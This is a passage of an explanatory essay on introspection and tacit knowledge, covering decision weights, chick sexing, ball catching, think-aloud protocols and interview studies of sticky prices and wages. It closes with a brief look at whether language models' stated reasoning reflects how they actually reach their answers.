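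The researchers doubt that this explains the whole gap. Deciders with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled their decider in age, race and similar traits. But demographic resemblance is a crude substitute for knowing somebody. It would be much harder for the woman to be more accurate than her sister, who remembers the bar.

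Alternatively, some participants may have been reporting a plan. A person faced with a hundred similar tables may decide early on to go by price and then follow that rule. She would know the rule because she had chosen it, and Nisbett and Wilson never denied that people know their plans. This would still be privileged knowledge of a decision procedure, and as useful to an interviewer as any other kind, but it would tell us little about people who never made a plan.

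To distinguish introspection from the alternatives, Morris and colleagues suggest changing how people weigh attributes in a way they couldn't predict, for instance with subtle visual cues, and checking whether they report the change. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) applies their comparison of stated and recovered weights to language models.

### Outside the attribute table

A hundred choices may be too many to resemble ordinary life. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, suspect that a long series tires people and leads them to decide by a single attribute, which is easy to report. They had 239 people make only 14 choices, each among three homes with six attributes, and repeat the task with new homes a day or two later. The weights people stated correlated with those recovered from their choices at about 0.54 the first time and 0.53 the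 second.

This much lower figure and the 0.80 measure different things. The higher one measures whether a person who says that price mattered more to her than garden size is right about that. The lower one measures whether the people who claim to care most about a single attribute, such as commuting time, really do. Someone can do well on the first measure by knowing what nearly everybody wants. The weights recovered from the shorter task were also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.47 between the two occasions, so no report could match them closely.

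The stated weights were surprisingly good at predicting choices. Those from the first occasion correctly predicted 81.5 percent of choices on the second, compared with 83.6 percent for the recovered weights and 33 percent for chance. Both predictions also used some information from the fitted model, such as which lot size each person liked best, so the 81.5 percent does not reflect the stated weights alone. Still, a person can be quite wrong about her weights and the weights she states can still predict which home she will choose, because many different sets of weights favor the same home. For example, home A beat the original home B under two quite different rules.

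*What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, reports a less encouraging result for food choices. In it, 471 people each made 27 choices between foods described by nine attributes. Only 12.9 percent correctly named the attribute that had counted most, when guessing would give 11 percent. But more than half of the participants showed no systematic strategy, and 27 choices are few for recovering nine weights. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that they needed about that many. People may know less about how they choose food, or the thesis may have compared their answers with poor estimates of their weights.

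The home and film choices also favoured accurate self-reports in other ways. Participants answered minutes after choosing, not a month later like the gift-shop owner. They also had little reason to hide a preference for a big kitchen, whereas a magistrate asked about the influence of a defendant's gender has far more reason to give the approved answer.

The attribute table also helped participants. It listed what might have influenced them, and the questions afterwards covered the same nine attributes. Participants didn't have to identify an unlisted influence, like the position of the stockings, or put it into words. The researchers did ask them to describe in their own words how they had chosen, but left those descriptions out of the analysis. A clothing store manager who looks at a shirt and judges that it will sell has no such table, and may not be able to name the attributes behind that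 judgment.

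## Skills that their owners cannot describe

In the 1940s, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true, and argued that the first does not consist of the second. On his view, a clothing store manager who can tell which shirts will sell, but can't say how, doesn't necessarily know less than a colleague with a theory about collars. Suppose the manager could judge a shirt intelligently only by first consulting a rule, such as "bright colours sell in spring". People can choose and apply rules well or badly, so the manager would need a second rule for using the first intelligently, a third for using the second, and so on without end, and could never judge the shirt.

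Ryle's regress shows that a person must at some point be able to act without consulting a rule, but not that skilled people can manage without facts. Neuroscientists often cite the patient H.M. as evidence that skill needs no factual knowledge, because he could still learn new movements after an operation left him unable to retain new facts. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* challenges this conclusion. H.M. could hardly have practised a task he had forgotten unless someone told him again what to do.

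The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example was that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how. But he added that the police had started giving witnesses collections of pictures of noses and mouths, which the witnesses could use to put together a face they could not describe. How much people can tell therefore depends partly on the tools the interviewer gives them.

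"I can't explain it" can describe at least three situations:

- **The knowledge was never in words.** Children learn to catch without anyone telling them which cue to use.
- **Practice has made it automatic.** A driver who once recited "clutch, gear, accelerator" now changes gear while arguing with a passenger.
- **Nobody has asked the right question.** The store manager may always feel the cloth, and would say so if someone asked what her hands were doing.

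Researchers disagree about how people normally learn movements. According to *Does implicit motor learning lead to greater automatization of motor skills*, traditional teaching methods assume learners must begin with facts and rules, which later become routine. Supporters of implicit learning think people can skip this verbal stage.

People may be able to describe a skill correctly without using that description to perform it. In *Chord skill*, 32 people practised pressing combinations of keys, called chords, and afterwards 20 knew exactly which ones they had practised. But those who knew more were not detectably faster, and participants said they had often reconstructed the chords when asked to write them down. They may have learned about their skill by using it.

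### How to catch a ball

When a ball is thrown straight at a catcher, he must decide whether to run forwards, run back or stay put. The useful cue is the angle of his gaze above the horizontal as he follows the ball. The tangent of that angle is the ball's height above his eye divided by its horizontal distance from him.

Suppose a ball travels 20 metres in two seconds, starting and finishing at eye level, and ignore air resistance. After *t* seconds its height is 4.9 × *t* × (2 − *t*) metres. Its distance from a catcher standing where it will come down is 10 × (2 − *t*) metres. Dividing the height by the distance cancels the (2 − *t*) and leaves

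tangent of gaze angle = 0.49 × *t*

The tangent rises at a steady rate, so the angle itself keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The pattern is different for a catcher who is standing in the wrong place:

| Seconds after the throw | Ball will land 3 m in front of him | Ball will reach his eye | Ball will land 3 m behind him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12° | 14° | 17° |
| 1.0 | 21° | 26° | 35° |
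| 1.5 | 25° | 36° | 61° |
| 1.9 | 13° | 43° | already past him |

The ball starts to fall after one second, but the catcher in the right place goes on raising his eyes until it arrives.

A running catcher can use the same pattern. If his gaze begins to drop as he runs forwards, he needs to speed up, and if it rises faster and faster, he needs to slow down. He doesn't have to work out where the ball will land. When the ball comes down to eye level, its height above his eyes is zero, so the tangent of his gaze angle would also be zero unless the ball's distance from him was zero too. If he has kept the angle rising all the way, he must be where the ball is.

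Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, report that this rule accounts for 99 percent of the variance in data on how fielders move, though it covers only balls coming straight at them. Like Friedman's billiard player, the fielder acts as if he were following a formula, but here the evidence includes his speed throughout the run as well as the catch. The researchers don't think he has a sentence about gaze angles stored in his mind. McLeod and a colleague had trained a simulated neural network to intercept balls, and it learned the same strategy without using sentences.

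Reed and colleagues asked 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games how they would know which way to run to catch a ball. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze, but he was trying to work out the answer on the spot and was wrong about how to use the angle. Some of the others credited "experience". The rest said they watched for the highest point of the ball's flight and ran forwards if it was closer to the thrower than to them. They can't have been doing this, because fielders set off in the right direction before the ball reaches its highest point, and nothing in their view marks that moment.

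People might know about the angle without thinking to mention it, so the researchers explained it to 24 students and asked how it would change for balls landing in five different places. Three judges scored each answer as right, half right or wrong. The average score was 28 percent for a ball caught at eye level and as high as 98 percent for other balls. Most students thought their gaze would go up and then down, and they were as confident about this as about their correct answers. Students who played for the university or at regional level did no better than the rest.

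The correct answers may not have come from experience either. Someone who pictures the throw from the side and assumes that his gaze goes wherever the ball goes will be right about a ball that falls short or flies overhead, and wrong only about one he can catch at eye level. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's suggestion that people answer from a plausible theory, which is sometimes true.

In a final experiment, nine students caught balls while concentrating on their gaze, then immediately chose from seven descriptions of how it had moved. For the catch closest to eye level, only one student correctly chose "up at a decreasing rate". Six chose "up and then remaining constant", and two thought their gaze had dropped sharply at the end. The six were nearly right, since the angle does level off, but the two who reported a drop were wrong about the direction of an eye movement they had made seconds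 earlier while paying attention to it. Nine people are too few to show how common such mistakes are.

An interviewer can sometimes reject an expert's stated rule without knowing the real one, by asking whether someone who followed the stated rule could do what the expert does. For example, a fielder who ran so that his gaze went up and then down would never catch the ball, so that cannot be the rule that successful fielders follow.

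### What surgeons leave out

Unlike catchers, surgeons first learn much of what they know in words, from books and lectures. Maura Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compares transcripts of the lessons with a list of 46 steps that the researchers drew up after interviewing three other surgeons.

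On average, the teachers left out 71 percent of the steps involving clinical knowledge, 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13 percent of the time. Some of these omissions may have mattered little to the students, who could see what the surgeon showed with her hands, which a transcript doesn't record. A teacher may also skip what she thinks her students already know.

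The researchers then interviewed the same three surgeons using cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for drawing out the steps and decisions in skilled work. On average, the surgeons described 44 percent of the steps without prompts and 66 percent with them, so they could evidently have put the additional steps into words all along. The 34 percent that the average surgeon still left out is harder to interpret. The list of steps came from interviews, so it should omit any step that no surgeon could describe. The study may therefore understate how much the surgeons knew but couldn't tell.

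Skilled people can still say a lot about what they are doing. In *Evidence for Skill Level Differences in the Thought Processes of Golfers*, highly skilled golfers talked about planning on 76 percent of their putts in a practice round, compared with 40 percent for moderately skilled golfers. Experts may have more to say about choosing a shot and less about how they move the club.

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from specialists. The specialists could decide one case after another but struggled to supply rules that a computer could follow. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called this the bottleneck. At least one famous example suggests that engineers should have been cautious about concluding that the missing knowledge could not be put into words.

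### A one-minute lesson in sexing chicks

Egg producers want to get rid of male chicks before paying to feed them, but day-old males and females look almost the same. Professional sexers squeeze open the chick's vent, look for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and are right more than 98 percent of the time. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide and just see that the chick is male or female.

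The psychologist Irving Biederman had occasionally studied a published set of pictures of these bumps for almost twenty years without finding the difference between males and females. Then he read about Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987), the researchers watched Carlson at work and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump was usually convex in males and flat or concave in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, and he agreed with it. The economist Alan Blinder would similarly expect a player to recognise a rule he cannot state.

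They turned the difference into a single page of instructions with drawings. Males look "round and fullish like a ball or watermelon", while females look flattish or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. Novices read the page in about a minute, and the share of the 18 pictures they sexed correctly rose from 60.5 to 84 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Another group of novices, who took the test twice without instructions, fell from 59 to 54 percent. Five professionals scored 72 percent.

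The novices had not become better than the professionals at the job. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, and the sexers were used to live chicks, whose bumps they can squeeze to see the shape more clearly. All five sexers got the same picture wrong because the photograph made a concave bump look convex. The researchers also tested the rule on the same 18 pictures they had used to find it, so it might do worse on new ones.

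Commercial sexing also requires high accuracy. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer had to be right more than 97 percent of the time to break even, and a beginner who got 90 percent right would have owed the hatchery $2.60 per hundred chicks. The sexers said they had needed about ten weeks to reach 95 percent accuracy, but between two and six years to reach their best, partly because they had to learn many rare types.

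It is harder to tell whether the experts were using the rule themselves. After the novices read the instructions, they tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores across the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This suggests that both groups relied on something similar, though some pictures may simply mislead anyone who looks at the right spot. The sexers said they looked at the bump but also matched chicks to "types". They may use the simple contrast for most chicks and remembered examples for the unusual ones.

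Biederman and Shiffrar's result is a reason not to assume a skill is inexpressible just because its owner can't express it. Carlson could point to the right place, and some sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy". The two psychologists could write down a rule that taught novices much of the visual part of the skill. None of the sexers remembered seeing such simple diagrams during training. A sexer who says "I just see it" may be accurately describing how deciding feels, but that is poor evidence that nobody could find a rule.

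A rule can also be easy to write down but useless to a learner. Polanyi worked out that a cyclist keeps his balance by steering into a curve. The sharpness of the curve depends on how far he is leaning divided by the square of his speed. Nobody learns to ride from this formula, because nobody can apply it fast enough. The rule for catching a ball is probably also too slow to apply. The chick-sexing rule did help novices, because they could already tell a convex shape from a concave one and only needed to know where to look. So "inexpressible" can mean that nobody can state the rule or that stating it doesn't teach the skill, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

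### When describing something does harm

Putting such knowledge into words may also disturb it. In 1990, the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while others did an unrelated writing task. Those who had described him were less likely to pick him out of a lineup. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing.

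Later studies found smaller effects, and some found none, so 31 laboratories repeated the experiment with the original video and lineup (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014, *Registered replication report*). They mistakenly had people describe the robber right after the video, whereas the main original experiment had them do so 20 minutes later. After the mistake was noticed, 22 of the laboratories ran the study again with the 20-minute delay. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes later tested both timings in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*. The table shows how many people correctly identified the robber without and with a description.

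| | Described at once, lineup later | Described after 20 minutes, lineup at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original experiments | 71% → 49% | 64% → 39% |
| Alogna and colleagues | 55% → 51% | 54% → 38% |
| Wilson and colleagues | 49% → 52% | 62% → 38% |

When people described the robber after a delay and then went straight to the lineup, the effect replicated in all 22 laboratories, with correct identifications falling by an average of 16 percentage points. When people described him immediately, the average drop was only 4 points, too small for any single laboratory to detect reliably. The two procedures differ in both the delay before the description and the delay after it, so comparing them can't show which delay matters.

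It is well established that describing the robber lowers witnesses' scores, but not that it damages their memory. Alogna and colleagues put the robber in every lineup, so they couldn't tell a witness who had forgotten his face from one who had become more cautious and answered "not present". Wilson and colleagues also used lineups without him, which let them separate memory from caution. They found that describing him after a delay made people both more cautious and worse at telling him from innocent men. Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, used the same order with 2,000 people and another video. They also found fewer correct identifications, but caution was enough to explain the drop.

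Wilson and colleagues also gave viewers' descriptions of the robber to students who had not seen the video, and asked them to find him in a lineup of eight. Fourteen percent picked him using descriptions written straight after the video, and 3 percent did using descriptions written 20 minutes later. Guessing would give about 12 percent. People who had watched the video but hadn't described the robber picked him out of a lineup about half the time. This is good support for Polanyi's example, since the witnesses knew the face well enough to recognise it but could pass on almost none of that knowledge in words.

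Describing a face can also help people recognise it later. Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*, review experiments that found this benefit. It was more likely when people described the face soon after seeing it and some time before the test. An interviewer who asks for a description early may therefore do no harm, and may even help the person remember.

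The evidence about physical skills is more mixed. In Flegal and Anderson's *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, golfers learned a putting task and then either described what they had done or did an unrelated verbal task. Better players who had described their putting needed about twice as many putts to return to their earlier standard as those who had done the other task, while describing it made no clear difference to weaker players. But in *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes*, golfers who explained their thinking aloud while putting did no worse. Talking during a putt may do less harm than spending several minutes describing it afterwards, or the effect may be less general than the first experiment suggested. Until someone settles this, a researcher who wants both a surgeon's best performance and her description of it would do well to film the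 operation before interviewing her.

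## How the form of the question changes the answer

Surgeons described more of the steps in an operation when researchers prompted them, so an interviewer who stops after one question will underestimate how much an expert can say. But a badly chosen question can lead people to make up an answer. In 1980, Ericsson and Simon proposed a model of memory that predicts when each will happen.

### What people can say while they work

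*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) assumes that what a person attends to stays briefly in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four items at a time. People can report these items directly, but new ones soon replace them. Some items reach long-term memory, though storing a new one there takes eight to ten seconds. A person may later fail to recall it, or may recall something similar instead.

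Some steps never enter short-term memory. When a person adds 3 and 4, she is aware of both numbers and of the 7, but not of the process that retrieved the 7. Practice makes more steps automatic, so a beginner can sometimes report a step that an expert no longer notices. If the model is right, there is little point in asking a fielder to describe the angle of his gaze as he runs, because he normally pays no attention to it.

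A think-aloud report, meaning the words someone speaks while doing a task, can reveal a lot even when it contains only a few items. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives examples of what someone might say while multiplying 24 by 36 in his head: "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see", "seven twenty". Six times 4 is 24, so he carries the 2 and adds it to 6 times 2 to get 14, which gives him 144. Then he adds 30 times 24, which is 720, to get 864. Someone who multiplied 36 by 25 and subtracted 36 would also get 864, but he might have said "nine hundred" on the way. Since the answers are the same, only the think-aloud reports show that the methods were different.

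Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation, according to how much extra work a person has to do in order to speak.

| Level | What the person does | Example | Predicted effect on the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Voices thoughts that are already in words | Saying "carry the 2" | None |
| 2 | Puts other thoughts into words without adding to them | Naming the shape she is picturing | She may work more slowly |
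| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Giving a reason for each move | She may do the task differently |

Some instructions that sound simple belong at level 3. For example, drivers told to report every traffic hazard have to keep checking whether what they see counts as one.

### A think-aloud session

Reypens and Levine (2017), in *To grasp cognition in action, combine behavioral experiments with protocol analysis*, describe how they ran such sessions with 57 people. Each participant looked for hidden oil on a landscape drawn on a board. She had 20 turns to choose where to drill, and after each one she learned how much oil she had found. The more she found, the more she earned. The sessions took place in a conference room, with one participant at a time:

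1. The participant reads the instructions and answers questions about them. The researchers send home anyone who gets the same question wrong more than once.
2. As practice, the experimenter asks her to look around the room and say what she is thinking. Ericsson and Simon recommend a warm-up such as 24 times 36, because people, especially students, tend to assume that they should explain themselves to the listener.
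3. She makes her choices while talking. The experimenter reminds her to think out loud but gives no help with the task.
4. Afterwards she answers general questions, such as "How did you try to make decisions?"
5. The researchers transcribe the recording, group phrases such as "play safe" and "bet" under headings such as risk, and check what she said against where she drilled.

The check in the last step is a big advantage of the method. If a participant says she is staying near a good spot, the researchers can measure how far she moved. But participants spoke only 256 words each on average, or at most 13 words per drilling decision, so a researcher can't assume that someone ignored a factor because she didn't mention it. The psychologist Karl Duncker wrote in 1945 that a think-aloud record is fairly reliable "only for what it positively contains".

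### Whether talking changes the thinking

In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature of some letters, such as size or colour, the experimenter had in mind. Another 20 worked silently. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but the people who talked took about 50 percent longer. Equal scores don't prove that the groups used the same methods, since people can reach a correct answer in different ways. Allen Newell and Simon made a more informative comparison by looking at the steps people took while searching for proofs in logic, including the dead ends. Seven people who thought aloud explored much the same possibilities as 64 who worked silently, though with only seven people thinking aloud, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

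*Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) provides the largest body of evidence, combining the results of 94 studies. According to Reypens and Levine, it confirmed that thinking aloud does not interfere with people's performance. Ericsson was testing his own theory, so a review by someone without a stake in it would be useful, but the result agrees with the individual experiments.

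Asking people for reasons can improve their performance. In a 1962 experiment by Gagné and Smith, people practised the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for every move later solved a harder version faster and in fewer moves than those who did not. In a follow-up, people who gave their reasons silently improved just as much, so the benefit evidently came from thinking of reasons rather than from saying them aloud.

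Giving reasons may also change how much weight people put on each factor. In an experiment by Baranowski, clinical psychologists judged two sets of profiles. Some had to talk through the second set and explain further when the experimenter asked. They took two or three times as long as when they worked silently, and a weighted sum fitted to their judgments of one set predicted their judgments of the other less well than it did for psychologists who worked silently both times. A researcher who asks people to justify each judgment as they make it may therefore record a more careful method than the one they normally use.

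### Questions that invite a theory

Asking people how they did a task after it is over won't disturb the task, but they may give a theory of how they did it instead of a memory of doing it. Ericsson and Simon list several ways people might answer "How did you do these tasks?" They may remember following a plan, recall a few cases and generalise from them, do one of the tasks again in their heads and describe that, or say how a sensible person would do it. The interviewer can't tell from the answer alone which of these they did.

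Questions about a particular occasion leave people less room to theorise. In a study that Ericsson and Simon cite as a good example, the interviewer asked pilots returning from combat to think of a time when they had felt badly disoriented, then asked what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. The long interviews after the photograph swaps were much like this, since each was about a single choice. An economist could ask the gift-shop owner about the last vase she priced before asking how she prices things in general.

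Pressing someone who has said "I don't know" can lead them to give a wrong answer. In an experiment by Rommetveit and Kvale, children played on a wheel of fortune where one kind of picture meant a win and another a loss. One boy had learned to predict the outcome correctly but said he didn't know how the pictures differed. When the experimenters insisted, he gave a wrong description. A researcher who saw only this description might conclude that the boy was mistaken about his own method, although his first answer, that he didn't know, was more accurate.

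Ericsson and Simon blamed many of the failures of self-report in Nisbett and Wilson's paper both on asking questions too late and on asking about things participants had never had in mind, such as how they would have reacted to a story with a passage missing. This is a good defence of think-aloud reports, but rewording a question cannot reveal an influence that people never paid attention to.

The defence could also become circular. If researchers treat every correct report as proof that the information was in short-term memory, and every mistake as proof that it wasn't, no result could count against the model. Ericsson and Simon reduce this risk by working out in advance what a person would need to keep in mind to do the task. That is easy for multiplication but much harder for choosing stockings, and they admitted that they could only speculate about what people had attended to in the experiments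 Nisbett and Wilson reviewed.

Even a question about one recent event can suggest its own answer. Suppose someone solves a sliding puzzle by first getting the top row right. She might mention this goal without prompting, name it when asked whether she had any goals, or say yes when asked whether she had tried to finish the top row first. Ericsson and Simon consider the unprompted remark the strongest evidence and the yes the weakest, since she could say yes without remembering anything.

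### Twelve theories in plain English

The economist Alan Blinder based a large study on questions that people could answer with a yes. He wanted to know why prices are "sticky", meaning slow to change when demand or costs change. Economists had many theories, but most predicted only that prices would move slowly, so price data could not show which was right. Almost every theory also described the reasoning that the person setting the price was supposed to follow. Blinder argued that someone who reasoned this way should recognise the reasoning when he heard it in plain English, even if he could not have explained it himself. If he rejected it, it probably wasn't how he decided.

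*Why Study Price Stickiness?* (Blinder, Canetti and colleagues, 1998) reports that 200 of 330 randomly chosen American firms, or 61 percent, agreed to take part. Blinder conducted a few of the interviews and 13 graduate students conducted the rest, usually in the executive's office. The interviewers described twelve theories of price stickiness, asked how important each was in the executive's own company, and rated each answer from 1 (totally unimportant) to 4 (very important).

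The lamp maker illustrates one of the theories. At an elasticity of 5 and a unit cost of $8, his most profitable price was $10. Suppose a slump reduces his unit cost to $7.50. That alone would make a lower price more profitable, but the customers who care most about price are the first to leave, so the elasticity falls to 4. His most profitable price is then $7.50 × 4/3, which is still $10.

The interviewers avoided the word "elasticity". They suggested that "when business turns down, a company loses its least loyal customers first", and that cutting markups would do little for sales because the remaining customers were not very sensitive to price. Then they asked, "Is this idea true in your company?" Almost 60 percent of firms said yes, but only about half of those, or 30 percent of all firms, considered it moderately or very important in explaining how quickly their prices changed. The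 first question alone would have made the theory look about twice as successful.

Before mentioning any theory, the interviewers had also asked each firm an open question about why it didn't change its prices more often. *On Sticky Prices* (Blinder, 1994) gives the answers of 171 firms. The table compares how many firms volunteered a reason with how many rated it moderately or very important after an interviewer described it.

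| Reason for sticky prices | Volunteered | Accepted when described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting for rivals to move first | 9% | 61% |
| Waiting for costs to change | 16% | 56% |
| Unwritten understandings with customers | 3% | 51% |
| Written contracts | 8% | 36% |
| Costs of changing prices | 16% | 30% |

Waiting for rivals came first among the twelve theories when interviewers described them, although fewer than one firm in ten had brought it up without prompting. Blinder acknowledged that the interviewers might have suggested ideas to people, but he doubted that this was a major problem. The gap may also arise because people usually give only one or two reasons when asked an open question but can accept as many as they like from a list. Some of the firms that volunteered "competitive pressures" may also have meant that they were waiting for their rivals.

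The executives didn't agree with every theory. Only 10 percent of firms accepted the theory that they avoid cutting prices because customers would think the quality had fallen, and only about a fifth accepted Blinder's own theory about inventories.

The reason executives volunteered most often was that changing prices would antagonise customers or cause them difficulties, which did not clearly match any of the twelve theories. Executives had brought it up so often in trial interviews that Blinder added it to a question about the costs of changing prices. That question also mentioned printing new catalogues, so an executive who said yes might have been worried about either customers or printing costs.

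### How far recognition can be trusted

Blinder's argument from recognition doesn't hold for every skill. Most of the students who had just caught a ball failed to recognise the correct description of how their gaze had moved. Executives are probably better at recognising how they set prices, since they often work with written figures and discuss their decisions with colleagues. But they may accept a theory because it sounds like good business. Blinder's team could have tested this by comparing the firms' ratings with guesses by executives in other industries, much as Nisbett and Wilson used outside observers.

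Blinder (1991), in *Why Are Prices Sticky?*, replies to sceptics of interviews by asking what they would use instead. Statistical tests had not eliminated the weaker theories, and such tests have their own problems, such as small samples and untested assumptions. Blinder and colleagues also point out that governments measure unemployment by interviewing people. They accept that interviews are a poor way to study tax evasion or collusion, and say they would trust people's behaviour over their words if the two conflicted.

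Blinder also had to drop one theory because he couldn't explain it to the people he tested the questionnaire on. According to the theory, firms prefer to change output rather than prices because they are less sure how a price change will affect their profits. That may well be true of firms whose managers have never thought of it in those terms.

One result suggests that executives sometimes misunderstood the questions, or that economists misunderstood the answers. The interviewers asked executives to imagine cutting prices by 10 percent, then asked, "by what percent would you expect your unit sales to rise?" Denslow points out in *Asking About Prices*, a review of Blinder's book, that 40 percent said sales would not rise at all. Taken literally, this means that their customers don't respond to lower prices. By contrast, at an elasticity of 5, the lamp maker would sell about 69 percent more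 lamps if he cut his price from $10 to $9.

Blinder suggested that the question hadn't made clear whether rivals would cut their prices too. If they did, the lamp maker might gain few customers. Denslow suggests that executives may instead have been thinking of the first few days after a cut, or remembering past cuts they had made because sales were already falling. Each reading would make the answer more sensible, but a questionnaire that records only "zero" gives no way to choose between them. An interviewer could have asked the executives why they wouldn't sell more.

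### Letting the respondent lead

Truman Bewley, an economist at Yale, asked many questions of that kind. In 1992 and 1993 he conducted 336 interviews, mostly in Connecticut, with managers, labour leaders and employment counsellors. He wanted to know why employers rarely cut pay in a recession, when many unemployed people would work for less. According to *Looking Inside the Labor Market* (Howitt, 2002), Bewley told interviewees what he was trying to understand and sent them possible questions in advance. He let them talk freely and kept most of his questions for the end. He also changed the questions between interviews as he learned what mattered.

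In his first interview, Bewley asked why the firm laid people off instead of cutting pay. He recalls the answer in *The Work Goes On* (2026), a podcast from Princeton University's Industrial Relations Section: "To get the misery out the door." Employees who take a pay cut stay at the firm and may resent it, while laid-off employees take their resentment with them. Bewley had paid little attention to morale at first, but he began asking about it because managers kept bringing it up. Sixty-nine percent of employers said that cutting pay would hurt morale and motivation.

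Howitt thinks economists should take these answers at face value, because surveys of employers in Britain, Sweden and the United States found similar ones. He sees no good reason to think that all these managers are deluded or conspiring to lie. But "It would be unfair to the staff" may be a socially approved account that managers have learned from one another.

The managers' experience is better evidence. Of 55 employers who had cut pay, 51 percent reported serious morale problems, and only 19 percent said morale had not suffered. But Bewley sought out firms that had cut pay, so these percentages may not hold for employers in general. Psychologists have found only a weak link between an individual worker's morale and performance. Managers may therefore exaggerate the damage a pay cut would do. Even so, their belief that it would hurt the firm could be their actual reason for not cutting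 pay.

Bewley then spent about 20 years studying prices. In his later book on price setting, he explains why he did not copy Blinder's method of asking about theories. If economists had overlooked the correct theory, nobody would ask about it. He had also found that such questions could make people quietly stop cooperating, because they thought a theory was silly or felt drawn into an intellectual contest with a professor. Bewley says Blinder's list did leave out the explanation for sticky prices that he found to apply most widely.

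His interviews also make the 40 percent who expected no extra sales look less confused. On the podcast, Bewley says that companies selling distinctive products compete on quality and don't believe lower prices would increase their sales. Some people in his wage interviews had said that competitors would match a price cut. Neither belief explains why these firms don't raise prices, but Blinder's respondents said they feared losing many customers if their rivals did not follow an increase. A firm that expects to gain nothing by cutting its price and to lose a lot by raising it has good reason to keep it the same.

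Because the conversations were loosely structured, executives worried that they might reveal something confidential, so Bewley could not choose firms at random. He began with friends and acquaintances and asked each person to refer him to others. This method, called snowball sampling, can produce a sample of people who know and resemble one another. Bewley tried to cover a wide range of industries, but he never gained access to internet commerce firms, and he didn't record how many people refused.

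His answers are also hard to count. If 30 people out of 100 mention rivals, the other 70 may have ignored their rivals or talked about something else. Howitt makes a similar criticism of the tables in the wage study, which count how many people mentioned a subject even though Bewley asked only some of them about it. The wage study shows that morale matters to many employers, but its percentages are therefore less reliable than Blinder's as estimates for American firms.

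### Three ways to question the gift-shop owner

If the gift-shop owner thinks aloud while pricing 20 new items, an economist might hear "forty-one across the road" just before she writes $40, and "twelve, so twenty-four" when she prices something her rival doesn't sell. He would learn both parts of her rule and when she uses each. But he might miss any step that has become automatic, and studying just one shop would take him an afternoon.

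He could instead describe a rule to her, such as charging slightly less than a nearby competitor, and ask whether it applies to her shop. She would probably recognise it, and he could put the same question to 200 owners and count the answers. But if she said yes, he still wouldn't know that she goes exactly a dollar lower, or that she prices everything else at twice its cost. He also wouldn't find out that she marks down things that have sat on the shelf too long unless he had thought to ask.

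In a long conversation she might bring up the shelf herself. She might also say "I double it", consider the question answered and never mention her rival. The economist could ask about particular items to find the exceptions, but he couldn't learn how common her method is from a few dozen conversations with her friends in the trade. And if she charges more, without noticing, for whatever she unpacked last, he is unlikely to discover this from anything she says. He would have to compare her price tags with the order she opened the boxes in.

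The economist should start with long conversations, use them to write his fixed questions, and then put those questions to a random sample of other owners. Blinder's study shows why the last step matters. While he was testing his questionnaire, an executive at a large manufacturer suggested that bureaucracy slows price changes. Blinder included this as one of his twelve theories, but only 14 percent of firms said it was at least moderately important.

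## Asking AI systems to explain their answers

Suppose the gift-shop owner asks a chatbot what to charge for a vase. It suggests $40, and when she asks why, it replies that $40 is twice what she paid. It may have arrived at the price that way, or it may just be repeating the kind of explanation people give for prices.

Chatbots run on language models, which calculate how probable each possible next word (or part of a word, called a token) is, given all the text so far. The chatbot picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts human writing well, then adjust them further by rewarding the replies they want. Because nobody writes the rules for the calculation, developers don't understand how their models do most of what they do, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges.

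### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

Before they answer, many models write out some reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought. This text can help a model reach its answer, because every word the model writes becomes part of the text it continues from. Suppose a model multiplying 24 by 36 writes that 6 times 24 is 144 and 30 times 24 is 720. It now only has to add those two numbers to get 864. If someone changed the 144 to 154, a model that relied on its written working would answer 874.

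If the user asks for an explanation after the model has answered 864, the explanation can't have helped produce that answer. It may still be right, because the calculations behind earlier words can feed into later ones, so the model might have some access to how it got the answer. But the model could also make up a good explanation from the question and answer alone, as an outsider could. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) warns that explanations given on request are often plausible but may have nothing to do with the computation that produced the decision.

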